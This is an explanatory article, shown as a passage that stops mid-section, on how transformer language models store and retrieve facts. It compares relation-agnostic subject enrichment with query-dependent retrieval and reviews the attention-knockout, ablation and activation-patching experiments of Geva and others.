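# How language models store and retrieve facts: subject enrichment independent of the relation versus retrieval shaped by the query

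## How a transformer completes a factual prompt

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. After training on enough writing, it also completes statements of fact. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", it ranks "Apple" first. Anything the model has retained about Beats Music is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, rather than in a table of companies and their owners. The model uses these weights to compute an answer in a single pass through its layers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, disagree about whether the network first assembles many facts about the subject and then picks one, or looks up the answer only after combining the subject with the question.

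The Beats Music prompt is the opening example in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The fact behind it has three parts: the subject (Beats Music), the relation (ownership) and the attribute (Apple), which many papers call the object. The query is the whole prompt, which names the subject and expresses the relation.

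Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name can break into several, as when "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". If we assume for simplicity that each word of the Beats Music prompt is one token, the prompt has five positions, two of which matter most. "Music" is the last subject token and the first position where the model can process the whole name, since at "Beats" the name could still be "Beats Electronics". "By" is the final position, where the model predicts the next token. Because the model predicts only one token there, researchers usually check only the beginning of a long attribute, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

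### The residual stream

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, one of the models that recur in this literature). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position: the output of an attention sublayer and the output of a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. With $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out normalisation steps and constant terms,

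$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Every sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, and what one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

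Because the stream is a plain sum, an experimenter can measure any one sublayer's contribution, remove it, or replace it with another. Most experiments on factual recall depend on this.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, the prediction comes only from the vector at "by", so information about Beats Music has to move from position two to position five somewhere in the layers.

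### Attention and the causal mask

Only attention can carry it there, since an MLP works on each position separately. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head does two things. It computes a set of weights $A_{ic}$ for how much position $i$ should draw on position $c$, and it applies a matrix, here $W_{VO}$, to the vectors it draws on:

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{c \le i} A_{ic}\, W_{VO}\, x_c^{\ell-1}$$

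The sublayer's output $a_i^{\ell}$ is the sum of its heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head performs two separable operations. The attention weights determine which positions it draws on, and $W_{VO}$ determines what it extracts from them and the form in which it outputs the result. A head can therefore transform a vector as well as copy it. It could in principle take in a vector representing a company and output one representing the company's owner, in which case the head itself would store facts.

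The condition $c \le i$ under the sum is the causal mask. In models that generate text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by setting the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero.

In the example, the vector at "Music" is therefore identical whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in". Because the relation comes after the subject, the model computes everything at the last subject token without any input from the relation. This follows from the architecture, which doesn't determine how much information the vector contains. The vector might already encode the owner, or only enough to identify the company. In "The owner of Beats Music is", the relation comes first, so the mask allows it to shape the subject's vector.

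BERT, an older model that appears in the early literature, has no causal mask. It was trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, so every position can draw on every other from the first layer on. A result about where BERT combines subject and relation therefore does not necessarily hold for a left-to-right model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave this difference as one reason to study GPT models separately.

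### MLPs as key-value memories

The MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $f$ between them:

$$m = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector in the residual stream at one position. The formula is easier to interpret as a sum over single neurons. If $k_n$ is the $n$-th row of $W_{in}$ and $v_n$ the $n$-th column of $W_{out}$, then

$$m = \sum_n f(k_n \cdot x)\, v_n$$

Each neuron compares the incoming vector $x$ with its row $k_n$. The better the match, the larger the coefficient $f(k_n \cdot x)$, and the more of the column $v_n$ the MLP adds to the stream. The rows act as keys that respond to patterns, and the columns as values that the layer retrieves when those patterns occur. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) On this reading, an MLP at "Music" could contain neurons whose keys match the vector for Beats Music and whose values push the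 stream towards "Apple".

This reading comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They credit the formal resemblance to Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2019), and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to the original transformer paper of 2017. The 2020 paper went further and examined what the memories hold. The researchers sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 passages of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. Some keys responded to a particular last word, others to a topic such as television shows.

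The key-value reading does not imply that one neuron holds one fact. In the same model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and the layer's output usually favoured a token that none of its individual values ranked first. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole pattern of activations $f(W_{in}x)$ as the key, and the matrix $W_{out}$ as a whole maps such patterns to values, so a fact can be spread over thousands of neurons and still count as one entry.

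Newer models complicate the formula slightly. Llama 3 and Qwen3 use a gated MLP, which *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes as

$$m = W_{down}\big(f(W_{gate}\, x) \odot (W_{up}\, x)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The columns of $W_{down}$ are still the values. Each coefficient, however, is now the product of two matches, one from $W_{gate}$ and one from $W_{up}$. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats the rows of $W_{up}$ as the keys and the gate as a learned factor that strengthens or weakens each of them. The key-value reading survives the change, with a less tidy notion of what a key is.

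### Three interventions and one readout

Researchers find out which of these parts a model uses for a given fact mostly by interfering with the computation while it runs, because they cannot tell from the architecture alone.

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced in their 2023 study of recall, stops one position from attending to another. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions, over a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). If stopping "by" from attending to "Music" in certain layers makes "Apple" much less probable, then information needed for the prediction passes directly from "Music" to "by" in those layers. That information could be the attribute itself, or a description of the subject from which later layers work out the attribute. If the probability does not fall, the information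 may have passed in layers outside the window or through a position in between.

Zero ablation deletes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, for instance $m_i^{\ell} = 0$ at the last subject token over ten successive layers. A large drop in the measured quantity shows that later computation depended on that output in some way. It is harder to tell how much of the drop reflects missing information, because zero is an arbitrary value that may never have occurred in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes "deletion", the loss of what the component carried, from "spoofing", the damage the replacement value does by feeding later layers something misleading or incoherent.

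To estimate the size of the second effect, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with the constant that hurt the model least. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, this did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing for the median component. Factual recall is a different task, so the figure does not transfer, but it is a good reason not to measure a component's role by how much performance drops after zeroing. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs is a common and somewhat gentler alternative.

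Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another run of the same model, which avoids artificial values. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves an internal state from the Louvre run, inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that state carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the request for a location. To study the relation, the experimenter keeps the landmark and varies the question, as in "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of". Causal tracing, a related method, creates its second run by adding noise to the subject's tokens.

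Patching a state from an intact run into a damaged one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching in the other direction tests whether the intact state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why the two tests can give different results. If a component needs two inputs at once, restoring only one doesn't restore the output, but damaging either one breaks it. A lookup that needs both subject and relation would be a circuit of this type. Redundancy produces the opposite pattern, because if either of two parts is enough to produce the answer, damaging one leaves the answer intact.

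Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer to rank tokens as if the model had stopped there. It doesn't change the run. If "Apple" ranks high at "Music", the vector contains the attribute in a form that the output matrix can decode. Only an intervention can test whether later layers use it. A low rank in an early layer is weak evidence that the attribute is missing, because the model may encode it there in another form. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives only an approximation and is least reliable in early layers.

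### CounterFact and the recurring models

Many of these experiments take their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test methods for editing facts in a model. It has 21,919 records on 20,391 subjects. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), CounterFact's sources are ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased factual prompts, and the public database Wikidata.

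Each record pairs a true attribute with a false one for an editing method to insert, for example that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine instead of physics. Further prompts test the scope of the edit. Some rephrase the original statement, and the edited model should give the new answer. Others ask about subjects that share the original attribute, such as another physicist, and the answer should not change.

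Researchers studying recall ignore the false attributes and use the records as queries, normally keeping only those that the model answers correctly. This left Geva and colleagues with 1,209 queries for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The selection is sensible because a wrong answer offers no successful recall to explain. However, the resulting accounts describe facts the model can produce on the first try, and they may not apply to facts it has learned only partially.

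Interventions of this kind need full access to a model's weights and internal states, so researchers rely on models that anyone can download. Most of the early results come from BERT, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. GPT-2 XL (2019) has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-J (2021) has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and it runs attention and MLP in parallel within each layer, so the MLP's input does not include what attention adds in that layer. Newer work has moved to Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares GPT models with both families and with DeepSeek's R1 distillations, which are Llama and Qwen models that have been trained further.

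## The two accounts and what each predicts

On the relation-agnostic enrichment account, a model retrieves facts about a company as soon as it has processed the company's name. When it processes "Beats Music", early and middle MLPs recognise the company and add many of its attributes, such as its owner and line of business, to the vector at "Music". They do this regardless of which relation follows. The model uses the relation later to select one of these attributes.

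Meng and colleagues proposed a version of the subject-enrichment account in 2022, calling it the "localized factual association hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes a subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. These outputs accumulate over the layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the final position. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), follows from this view. It computes a key from the subject alone, averaged over short random texts that end in the subject's name, and pairs the key with a value that encodes both the relation and the new attribute.

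Geva and colleagues placed the enrichment in earlier layers and added a selection step, in which the relation reaches the final position, where attention heads use it to extract the attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) use the strongest wording in *Summing Up The Facts*, where they credit Meng and colleagues with finding that early MLPs enrich the subject by "simultaneously looking up all known facts".

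On the query-dependent account, the vector at "Music" does little more than identify the company. The model finds "Apple" only after it has combined the company with the question about ownership. Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed an early relative of this view, the knowledge neuron thesis, based on work with BERT. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the thesis as the claim that two to five MLP neurons store a complete fact, with subject, relation and attribute as one unit.

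Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Knowledge Localization* that for many facts, the neurons involved depend on the query rather than the fact, so two rewordings of one question can rely on different neurons. They also argue that attention selects which neurons become active. The claim that wording matters is stronger than the account needs, because two rewordings share both subject and relation, and a lookup keyed on those could treat them identically.

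### Three questions that need separate answers

Disputes between these accounts often conflate three questions: whether the subject's state depends on the relation, whether that state already contains the requested attribute, and which component selects or looks up the answer.

In a left-to-right model, the causal mask prevents the subject's state from depending on a relation that comes after it. Finding the same vector at "Music" before two different relations therefore only confirms that the mask works. It is not evidence for enrichment, because the vector would also stay the same if it contained only the company's identity.

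In relation-first prompts such as "Who owns Beats Music?", the causal mask does not stop the relation from affecting what the MLPs at "Music" retrieve. They could use the relation to retrieve only the owner, or ignore it and retrieve the usual set of facts about Beats Music. Only experiments can show which a given model does.

BERT's representation of the subject isn't guaranteed to be independent of the relation, whichever comes first in the prompt. The same is true of masked diffusion language models, a newer type that also fills in hidden tokens using context from both sides. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that one of them, LLaDA-8B, mixes the relation into the subject. When they allowed the subject's tokens in the first attention layer to attend only to the words of the relation, 84% of the layer's causal effect on the answer remained,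 compared with 21% when the tokens could attend only to the subject. The layer's own effect was a modest 0.24, on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the answer, but together with the MLPs of the next eight layers it reached 0.94. Guo and colleagues conclude that those MLPs look up the fact from the combined vector. They found the same pattern in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B. Transformers can therefore learn query-dependent lookup at the subject when the attention mask permits it. A left-to-right model might not do the same on relation-first prompts, because its training also included many texts in which the relation came too late to affect the subject's representation.

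Whether the subject's state already contains the attribute depends on what "contains" means. Anyone with a table of companies can find the owner from a vector that only identifies Beats Music, so a useful criterion has to exclude this case. One way is to fit a simple decoder for ownership on some companies and test it on others. If it works on the others, the owner was present in a common format. If the decoder has to be fitted to each company separately, it is looking up the owner rather than reading it from the state.

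Weaker tests leave room for both accounts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B by copying it into all later layers at the same position. For most attributes, the model still answered correctly when they froze the vector in the early-middle layers, so they conclude that the attribute is fully available by then. But the rest of the network kept running, including the later layers at the final position, so a vector that merely identifies the subject could also pass this test. Vocabulary projection is ambiguous too. When Geva and colleagues projected the subject's state at the moment of extraction, the attribute had an average rank of about 1,000 among some 50,000 tokens. This rank is high for one candidate among many but low for an answer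 that the model only needs to copy.

The final position clearly matters for selecting or looking up the answer, though its role can be narrow. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on fictional capitals written as "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly but failed every time on "- Capital of X:". When they replaced the state just before the answer with the one from the successful prompt, accuracy on the failing prompt rose from 0 to 96%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. The form of the query therefore controlled whether retrieval succeeded. Yet a state taken from one fact also helped with other facts, even those about a different relation, which suggests that the state enables retrieval in general more than it specifies a particular subject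 and relation. The result is compatible with the country's vector already containing the capital.

### A toy version of each design

Suppose a model knows two relations, owner and field, for two companies. Beats Music belongs to Apple and deals in music, and YouTube belongs to Google and deals in video.

In the enrichment design, the subject vector has four coordinates. The first two form the owner subspace (Apple, Google), and the last two form the business subspace (music, video). An MLP neuron that recognises Beats Music writes both attributes at once:

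$$x_{\text{Beats}} = (1,0,0,0) + (0,0,1,0) = (1,0,1,0)$$

YouTube becomes $(0,1,0,1)$ in the same way. For a prompt about the first subject's owner, a selector keeps the first two coordinates and sets the rest to zero, which leaves $(1,0,0,0)$, and the model outputs "Apple". For a prompt about its business, the selector keeps the last two coordinates and the model outputs "music". An attention head could act as the owner selector if its matrix $W_{VO}$ used only the owner coordinates and the head attended to the subject only when information about the ownership relation had reached the final position.

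In the query-dependent design, the subject's state supplies only a signal $s$, which is 1 for Beats Music and 0 otherwise. Another signal $r$ is 1 for ownership and 0 otherwise. A neuron with bias −1.5 combines them:

$$h = \max(0,\; s + r - 1.5)$$

When both signals are present, $h = 0.5$. The sum inside the brackets is −0.5 with only one signal and −1.5 with neither, so $h = 0$ in both cases. The neuron's output column points towards "Apple", so the model produces Apple only for this company and this relation. In a subject-first prompt, the neuron cannot fire at "Music" because $r$ is always 0 there. It fires at a later position, after attention has brought the company's identity there.

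For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, with one attribute per pair, the enrichment design needs $N$ subject neurons and $R$ selectors, while the query-dependent design needs $N \times R$ pair neurons. With 1,000 subjects and 10 relations, that is 1,010 units against 10,000. The enrichment design uses fewer detectors but stores as much information, because each subject neuron's output column is a sum of $R$ attributes and the layer still holds $N \times R$ links between subjects and attributes. One vector also has to hold $R$ answers, most of which the prompt will never use. When the model learns about a new company, the enrichment design needs only one new neuron, which works with all existing selectors, while the query-dependent design needs $R$ new neurons.

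*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) provides two terms for describing this contrast. "Feature combination" merges many inputs into one output, as when an MLP merges "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single feature for the athlete. "Feature recall" maps one input to one or more stored outputs, as when the athlete feature retrieves basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Both toy designs combine first and recall afterwards. They differ in whether the model combines only the parts of a name before recall or also adds the relation.

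Beckmann suggests telling the two operations apart by how much of an output's total incoming weight comes from its largest input. The pair neuron has weights of 1 and 1, so that share is 0.5. With a bias of −0.5, the share would still be 0.5, but the subject alone would make the neuron fire. At least in this toy case, a researcher can't tell the operations apart from the incoming weights alone and has to observe when the neuron fires.

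### Positions between the two

Chughtai and colleagues describe a mechanism that adds up contributions from separate attention heads, without a selector or a pair neuron. When the prompt asks for the country of the Colosseum, some heads promote facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, and others promote countries, such as Italy and Spain. If each promotion adds 1, Italy scores 2 while Rome and Spain each score 1. The heads that respond to the subject can promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.

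Addition of this kind cannot be the whole mechanism. Marie Curie came from Poland and became a French citizen, so Poland and France would both score 2 on a question about her country of origin. The mechanism has to distinguish country of origin from country of citizenship, as well as countries from other words. Chughtai and colleagues also find mixed heads, which use the subject and relation together and favour the correct attribute.

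Geva and colleagues separate enrichment from extraction less strictly than summaries of their work suggest. They report that the heads that extract attributes often encode subject-attribute links in their own weights, so these heads take part in the lookup even if the MLPs have already enriched the subject. Hochman and colleagues report that, for most facts they examined, at least one alternative set of layers could produce the attribute from the subject. A model with this redundancy could use both mechanisms for the same fact.

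The answer may also vary from fact to fact. Chen and colleagues treat facts whose neurons stay the same across rewordings as a special case of their account, and speculate that these are the facts a model has learned well. Niu and colleagues reject the premise that MLPs store facts. The method that finds knowledge neurons also traced the grammatical number of "this" and "these" to a couple of neurons, so Niu and colleagues describe the contents of MLPs as "token expression patterns". In their view, a neuron can raise the probability of "Apple" without holding any knowledge about ownership.

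### What would tell them apart

Both accounts predict the same result for some obvious experiments. Stopping "by" from attending to "Music" in every layer should damage the answer, and inserting YouTube's vector at "Music" should produce "Google". The table lists experiments for which the pure forms of the accounts predict different results.

| Experiment | Relation-agnostic enrichment | Query-dependent retrieval |
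|---|---|---|
| **Blocking:** delete MLP outputs at the last subject token, but keep enough to identify the subject | The model loses the answer and the subject's other attributes | The model still answers, because the lookup happens later |
| **Blocking:** delete MLP outputs at the final position after subject and relation have both arrived | Little damage, if attention has already extracted the attribute | The model loses the answer, if MLPs do the lookup |
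| **Patching:** in "The owner of Beats Music is", insert the state at "Music" from "The founder of Beats Music is" | "Apple" remains the answer | "Apple" becomes less likely, if the model had used the relation at "Music" |
| **Neurons:** compare active neurons across questions about one subject | The same neurons fire at the subject for every relation | Different neurons fire for each relation and, according to Chen and colleagues, often for each wording |
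| **Edits:** change the owner through an MLP at the last subject token | The new owner appears under every wording, and the subject's other facts survive if the change stays in the owner subspace | The edit disturbs a state that every lookup about the subject uses, so other facts may change and some wordings may still give the old owner |

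## Blocking attention and deleting sublayers

The three-stage account of factual recall comes from experiments that Geva and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in 2023. In this account, the model enriches the subject, passes the relation to the final position and then extracts the attribute. Different experiments support each stage, and some are more convincing than others.

### When subject and relation reach the final position

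Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending either to the subject's tokens or to all the other tokens, one window of layers at a time. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the final position before information about the subject.

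Most of what the subject contributes comes from its last token. When the researchers blocked attention to all but one subject token, the model usually still predicted the answer if the remaining token was the last one. Otherwise, the answer typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability.

Information can leak around such a block through other layers or positions. Geva and colleagues reply that they block several neighbouring layers to limit leakage, and that a connection they find critical is still critical even if some information leaks elsewhere. This is a good answer for large effects, because leakage can hide an effect but not create one. Small effects are harder to interpret, since leakage may be hiding a larger one. Blocking the relation's tokens does little in the upper layers, but this may only mean that the final position already has the information. In GPT-2 XL, blocking these tokens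 in any single layer made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the model processes the relation over several layers.

A more serious complication is that blocking attention to the prompt's first token substantially lowers the answer's probability, whatever the token is. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a likely cause, the "attention sink" that Xiao and colleagues identified, in which models direct a disproportionate share of their attention to the first few tokens regardless of meaning. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first token belongs to the subject, so some of the drop in probability from blocking attention to the subject may have nothing to do with Beats Music.

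Geva and colleagues noticed this and repeated the experiment with the first position left unblocked. The largest effect of blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation's tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained in the same order, and the researchers consider their main finding unchanged. That seems fair for the order, but 40% is probably the better measure of how much the answer depends on the subject.

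The order is also less clear in some other models. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on three multilingual models in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* Subject information again reached the final position mostly in later layers. But in XGLM, the other tokens remained important until the end, and in EuroLLM and mT5 their influence peaked twice, once early and once late. Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockout alone cannot establish how the relation's information travels.

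Even if information about the subject and the relation reached the final position in a perfectly clear order, that would not decide between the two accounts, because under both accounts both kinds of information must get there.

### What the subject's vector contains

To examine the vector itself, Geva and colleagues introduced the attributes rate. They took the 50 top-ranked tokens in a vector's vocabulary projection, leaving out common words and fragments, and measured the share that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. It was much lower in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. In GPT-2 XL, the best single token of a subject's name reached 19% on average and the mean of all its tokens only 4%, so the layers must add most of the related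 words.

However, a token can be related to a subject without expressing a fact about it. The candidate list for each subject contained over 1,000 tokens on average, and a token qualified by appearing in the paragraphs, whatever its connection to the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL at layer 40 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, they include two of his teams, the Oilers and the Canucks, but also the Islanders and the Leafs, for whom he never played. Wikipedia paragraphs about a player are likely to mention his opponents, so a high rate doesn't show that the vector distinguishes his teams from others in the league.

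The requested attribute may not be among the tokens that the attributes rate counts, since its average rank of about 1,000 is far outside the top 50. A few very poor ranks can skew an average, so the attribute may still have made the top 50 for some queries, but the rate doesn't measure whether it did.

Geva and colleagues also address the possibility that the rate rises only because vectors become easier to decode in later layers. They point out that the rate is already low for the embeddings and continues to increase in the last few layers, where the projection works best, so poor decoding is unlikely to explain the whole rise. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it doesn't show that the related words are stored facts.

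The researchers then deleted sublayers to find the source of these words. They zeroed the outputs of either the MLPs or the attention sublayers at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88%, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

They also examined which neurons contributed most to the MLP outputs. For Beats Music, one such neuron in layer 20 promotes "Apple", but also "Technologies", "cloud", "software" and "iPod". It seems to represent a topic more than an owner. The examples are hand-picked, and the researchers left a systematic count to future work.

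The 88% figure may partly reflect the "spoofing" that Li and Janson warn about, since zeroing ten layers of outputs produces a highly unusual state. Li and Janson list the 2023 study among those that rely on zero ablation, and Geva and colleagues do not discuss the problem. The comparison with attention is a partial control, since zeroing ten attention outputs is also artificial but did much less damage. The control would be better if the two kinds of sublayer added vectors of similar size, because removing a larger vector distorts the stream more.

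Replacing each output with its average would not remove the problem either. Li and Janson studied a name-completion task in GPT-2 small and found that, for the median component, replacing the output with the least harmful constant did only 33% as much damage as replacing it with the average.

Whatever replacement value is used, deleting early MLPs can't show whether they add the related words themselves or identify the company. If they identify the company, deleting them would also remove everything that depends on its identity, so the related words would disappear in either case. The experiment also measured only the related words, not the answer, so it doesn't show that the model needs those words to answer the question.

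### How the answer gets to the final position

Geva and colleagues next projected each sublayer's update at the final position onto the vocabulary, and counted an extraction event whenever the top-ranked token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, attention produced at least one event in 68.2% of queries and MLPs in 31.3%. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. The researchers conclude that attention is the main mechanism of extraction for factual queries, though not the only one.

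This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that MLPs at the final position look up the answer. If an attention sublayer has already written "Apple", there is little left for a later MLP to retrieve. But attention did no extraction in nearly a third of GPT-2 XL's queries, and in some of those an MLP was the only sublayer to rank the answer first. Fierro and colleagues found that MLPs did most of the extraction in most languages in XGLM and EuroLLM, but that attention dominated in English, as it did in GPT-2 XL.

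Extraction by attention also does not imply that the attribute was already in the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues cite the attribute's low rank in that vector as evidence that attention does more than copy it. They also searched the heads' weights for links between subjects and attributes. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that maps one of the subject's tokens to the attribute, such as "iPod" to "Apple" for the subject "iPod Classic". This analysis is approximate because it applies the weights to token embeddings, while the heads normally receive vectors that earlier layers have processed.

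If such a head attends to "iPod" only when the question is about the manufacturer, the lookup depends on both the subject and the relation, even though it happens in the extraction step of the three-stage picture.

To test whether extraction requires an enriched subject, the researchers took the subject's vectors from an early layer and fed them to the attention sublayers in all later layers. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same with the non-subject tokens had a weaker effect, which suggests that the model finishes processing them earlier. The method doesn't set anything to zero, but it still gives the upper attention heads vectors in a form they would not normally receive.

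The result confirms that the subject's vector has to pass through more layers before attention can use it fully, but it does not show what those layers add. An early vector may lack the subject's attributes or may not yet identify the subject clearly, and either would impair extraction. A large part of the improvement also came from the first layer alone, which is hard to explain if attributes build up only gradually.

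None of these experiments compares the same subject under different relations. CounterFact would make this difficult, because it has only one question about most of its subjects. The comparison matters for prompts that put the relation first, because the causal mask lets the subject attend to the relation in those prompts. For these, Geva and colleagues measured only the layers at which information reached the final position, and the subject's information arrived in the same layers as before. They did not block the subject's attention to the relation or check whether the subject's vector changed with the relation.

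The claim that enrichment is relation-agnostic therefore rests on the variety of the top tokens. For Iron Man, they include "Marvel", "comics", "armor" and "Stark", which would not all be relevant to any single question. The model therefore probably does not retrieve only the requested attribute at the subject. But a relation stated before the subject could still change which of these tokens rank highest, and the experiments would not have detected this.

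### Newer architectures

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They zeroed attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token over five consecutive layers, using 100 correctly completed CounterFact prompts. Instead of the attributes rate, they used an "objects rate", which also counts near-synonyms of the Wikipedia words, such as "laptop" for "computer". This makes the measure less sensitive to wording, but it still counts related words rather than facts.

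In most of the GPT and Llama models, deleting early MLPs caused a large drop, consistent with the 2023 result. In Qwen2.5 models, deleting early attention outputs also caused a large drop. Choe and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more to recall than MLPs do in these models.

Another of their tests gives a different answer. Using a variant of causal tracing, they added noise to the subject, restored a clean state, and then held either the attention or the MLP outputs at their noisy values. If the restored state works through a given kind of sublayer, this should remove its benefit. In the layers where the effects were most concentrated, the benefit fell as follows:

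| Model | Attention held at noisy values | MLPs held at noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |

Qwen looks almost the same as Llama on this test, and both depend mainly on MLPs. Choe and colleagues trust the deletion results more because, they argue, information can take another route when only some attention layers are disturbed. They may be right, but zeroing can err in the other direction by exaggerating a component's importance. Without a third test to settle the conflict, it is too early to say that Qwen stores its facts in attention.

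The results also don't divide strictly by model family. Llama 3.2 3B behaved like the Qwen models, the 14B DeepSeek distillation of Qwen relied on both kinds of sublayer, and the 7B distillation gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none explained the pattern.

They also tested whether early attention in Qwen merely joins the parts of a long name, using 100 prompts whose subjects are each a single token. Early attention remained important in causal tracing on these prompts. Joining cannot explain this result, because a one-token subject has no parts to join.

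If the Qwen result holds up, it changes our picture of which component enriches the subject more than it changes either account. The effect still occurs in early layers at the last subject token. The result would be compatible with relation-agnostic enrichment in which attention does much of the enriching, or with query-dependent retrieval in which early attention helps identify the subject.

### Correct answers without recall

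The 2023 study and its successors kept only queries that the model answered correctly, assuming that a correct answer involves recall. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024). GPT-2 XL correctly completes "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy", but anyone could guess this from the name.

The researchers examined the 1,209 queries that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, the same number that Geva and colleagues used. They found 510 that the model may have answered by a shortcut. The wording of the prompt was enough to suggest the answer in 335 of these, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. They also used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject is, since a model is less likely to have memorised facts about obscure subjects. Only 478 queries had a well-known subject and no detectable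 shortcut. A few queries were faulty. One reads "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", and the model's answer, "French", counted as correct.

Some of the attention heads that Geva and colleagues interpreted as storing knowledge could be linking parts of names to nationalities or places, rather than storing facts about individual people. Their examples include heads that map "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish". For the subject Philippus van Limborch, the head that produced "Amsterdam" did so from the token "van". This could be a reasonable guess from a Dutch name, without any knowledge of the man.

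Saynova and colleagues built new datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models to separate recall from other kinds of completion. A prediction counted as exact recall if it was correct, concerned a well-known subject, involved no detectable shortcut, and ranked among the model's top three for at least five rewordings. It counted as guesswork if it was plausible, concerned an obscure subject, and appeared under only one wording. For shortcuts, they used confident predictions about invented names such as "Serok Nuvrome", since a model cannot have memorised facts about people who don't exist. As a baseline, they used ordinary Wikipedia sentences cut off before a word that was not a fact.

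They then repeated the attention knockout on GPT-2 XL. The table compares the approximate largest drops in the prediction's probability with the 2023 figures.

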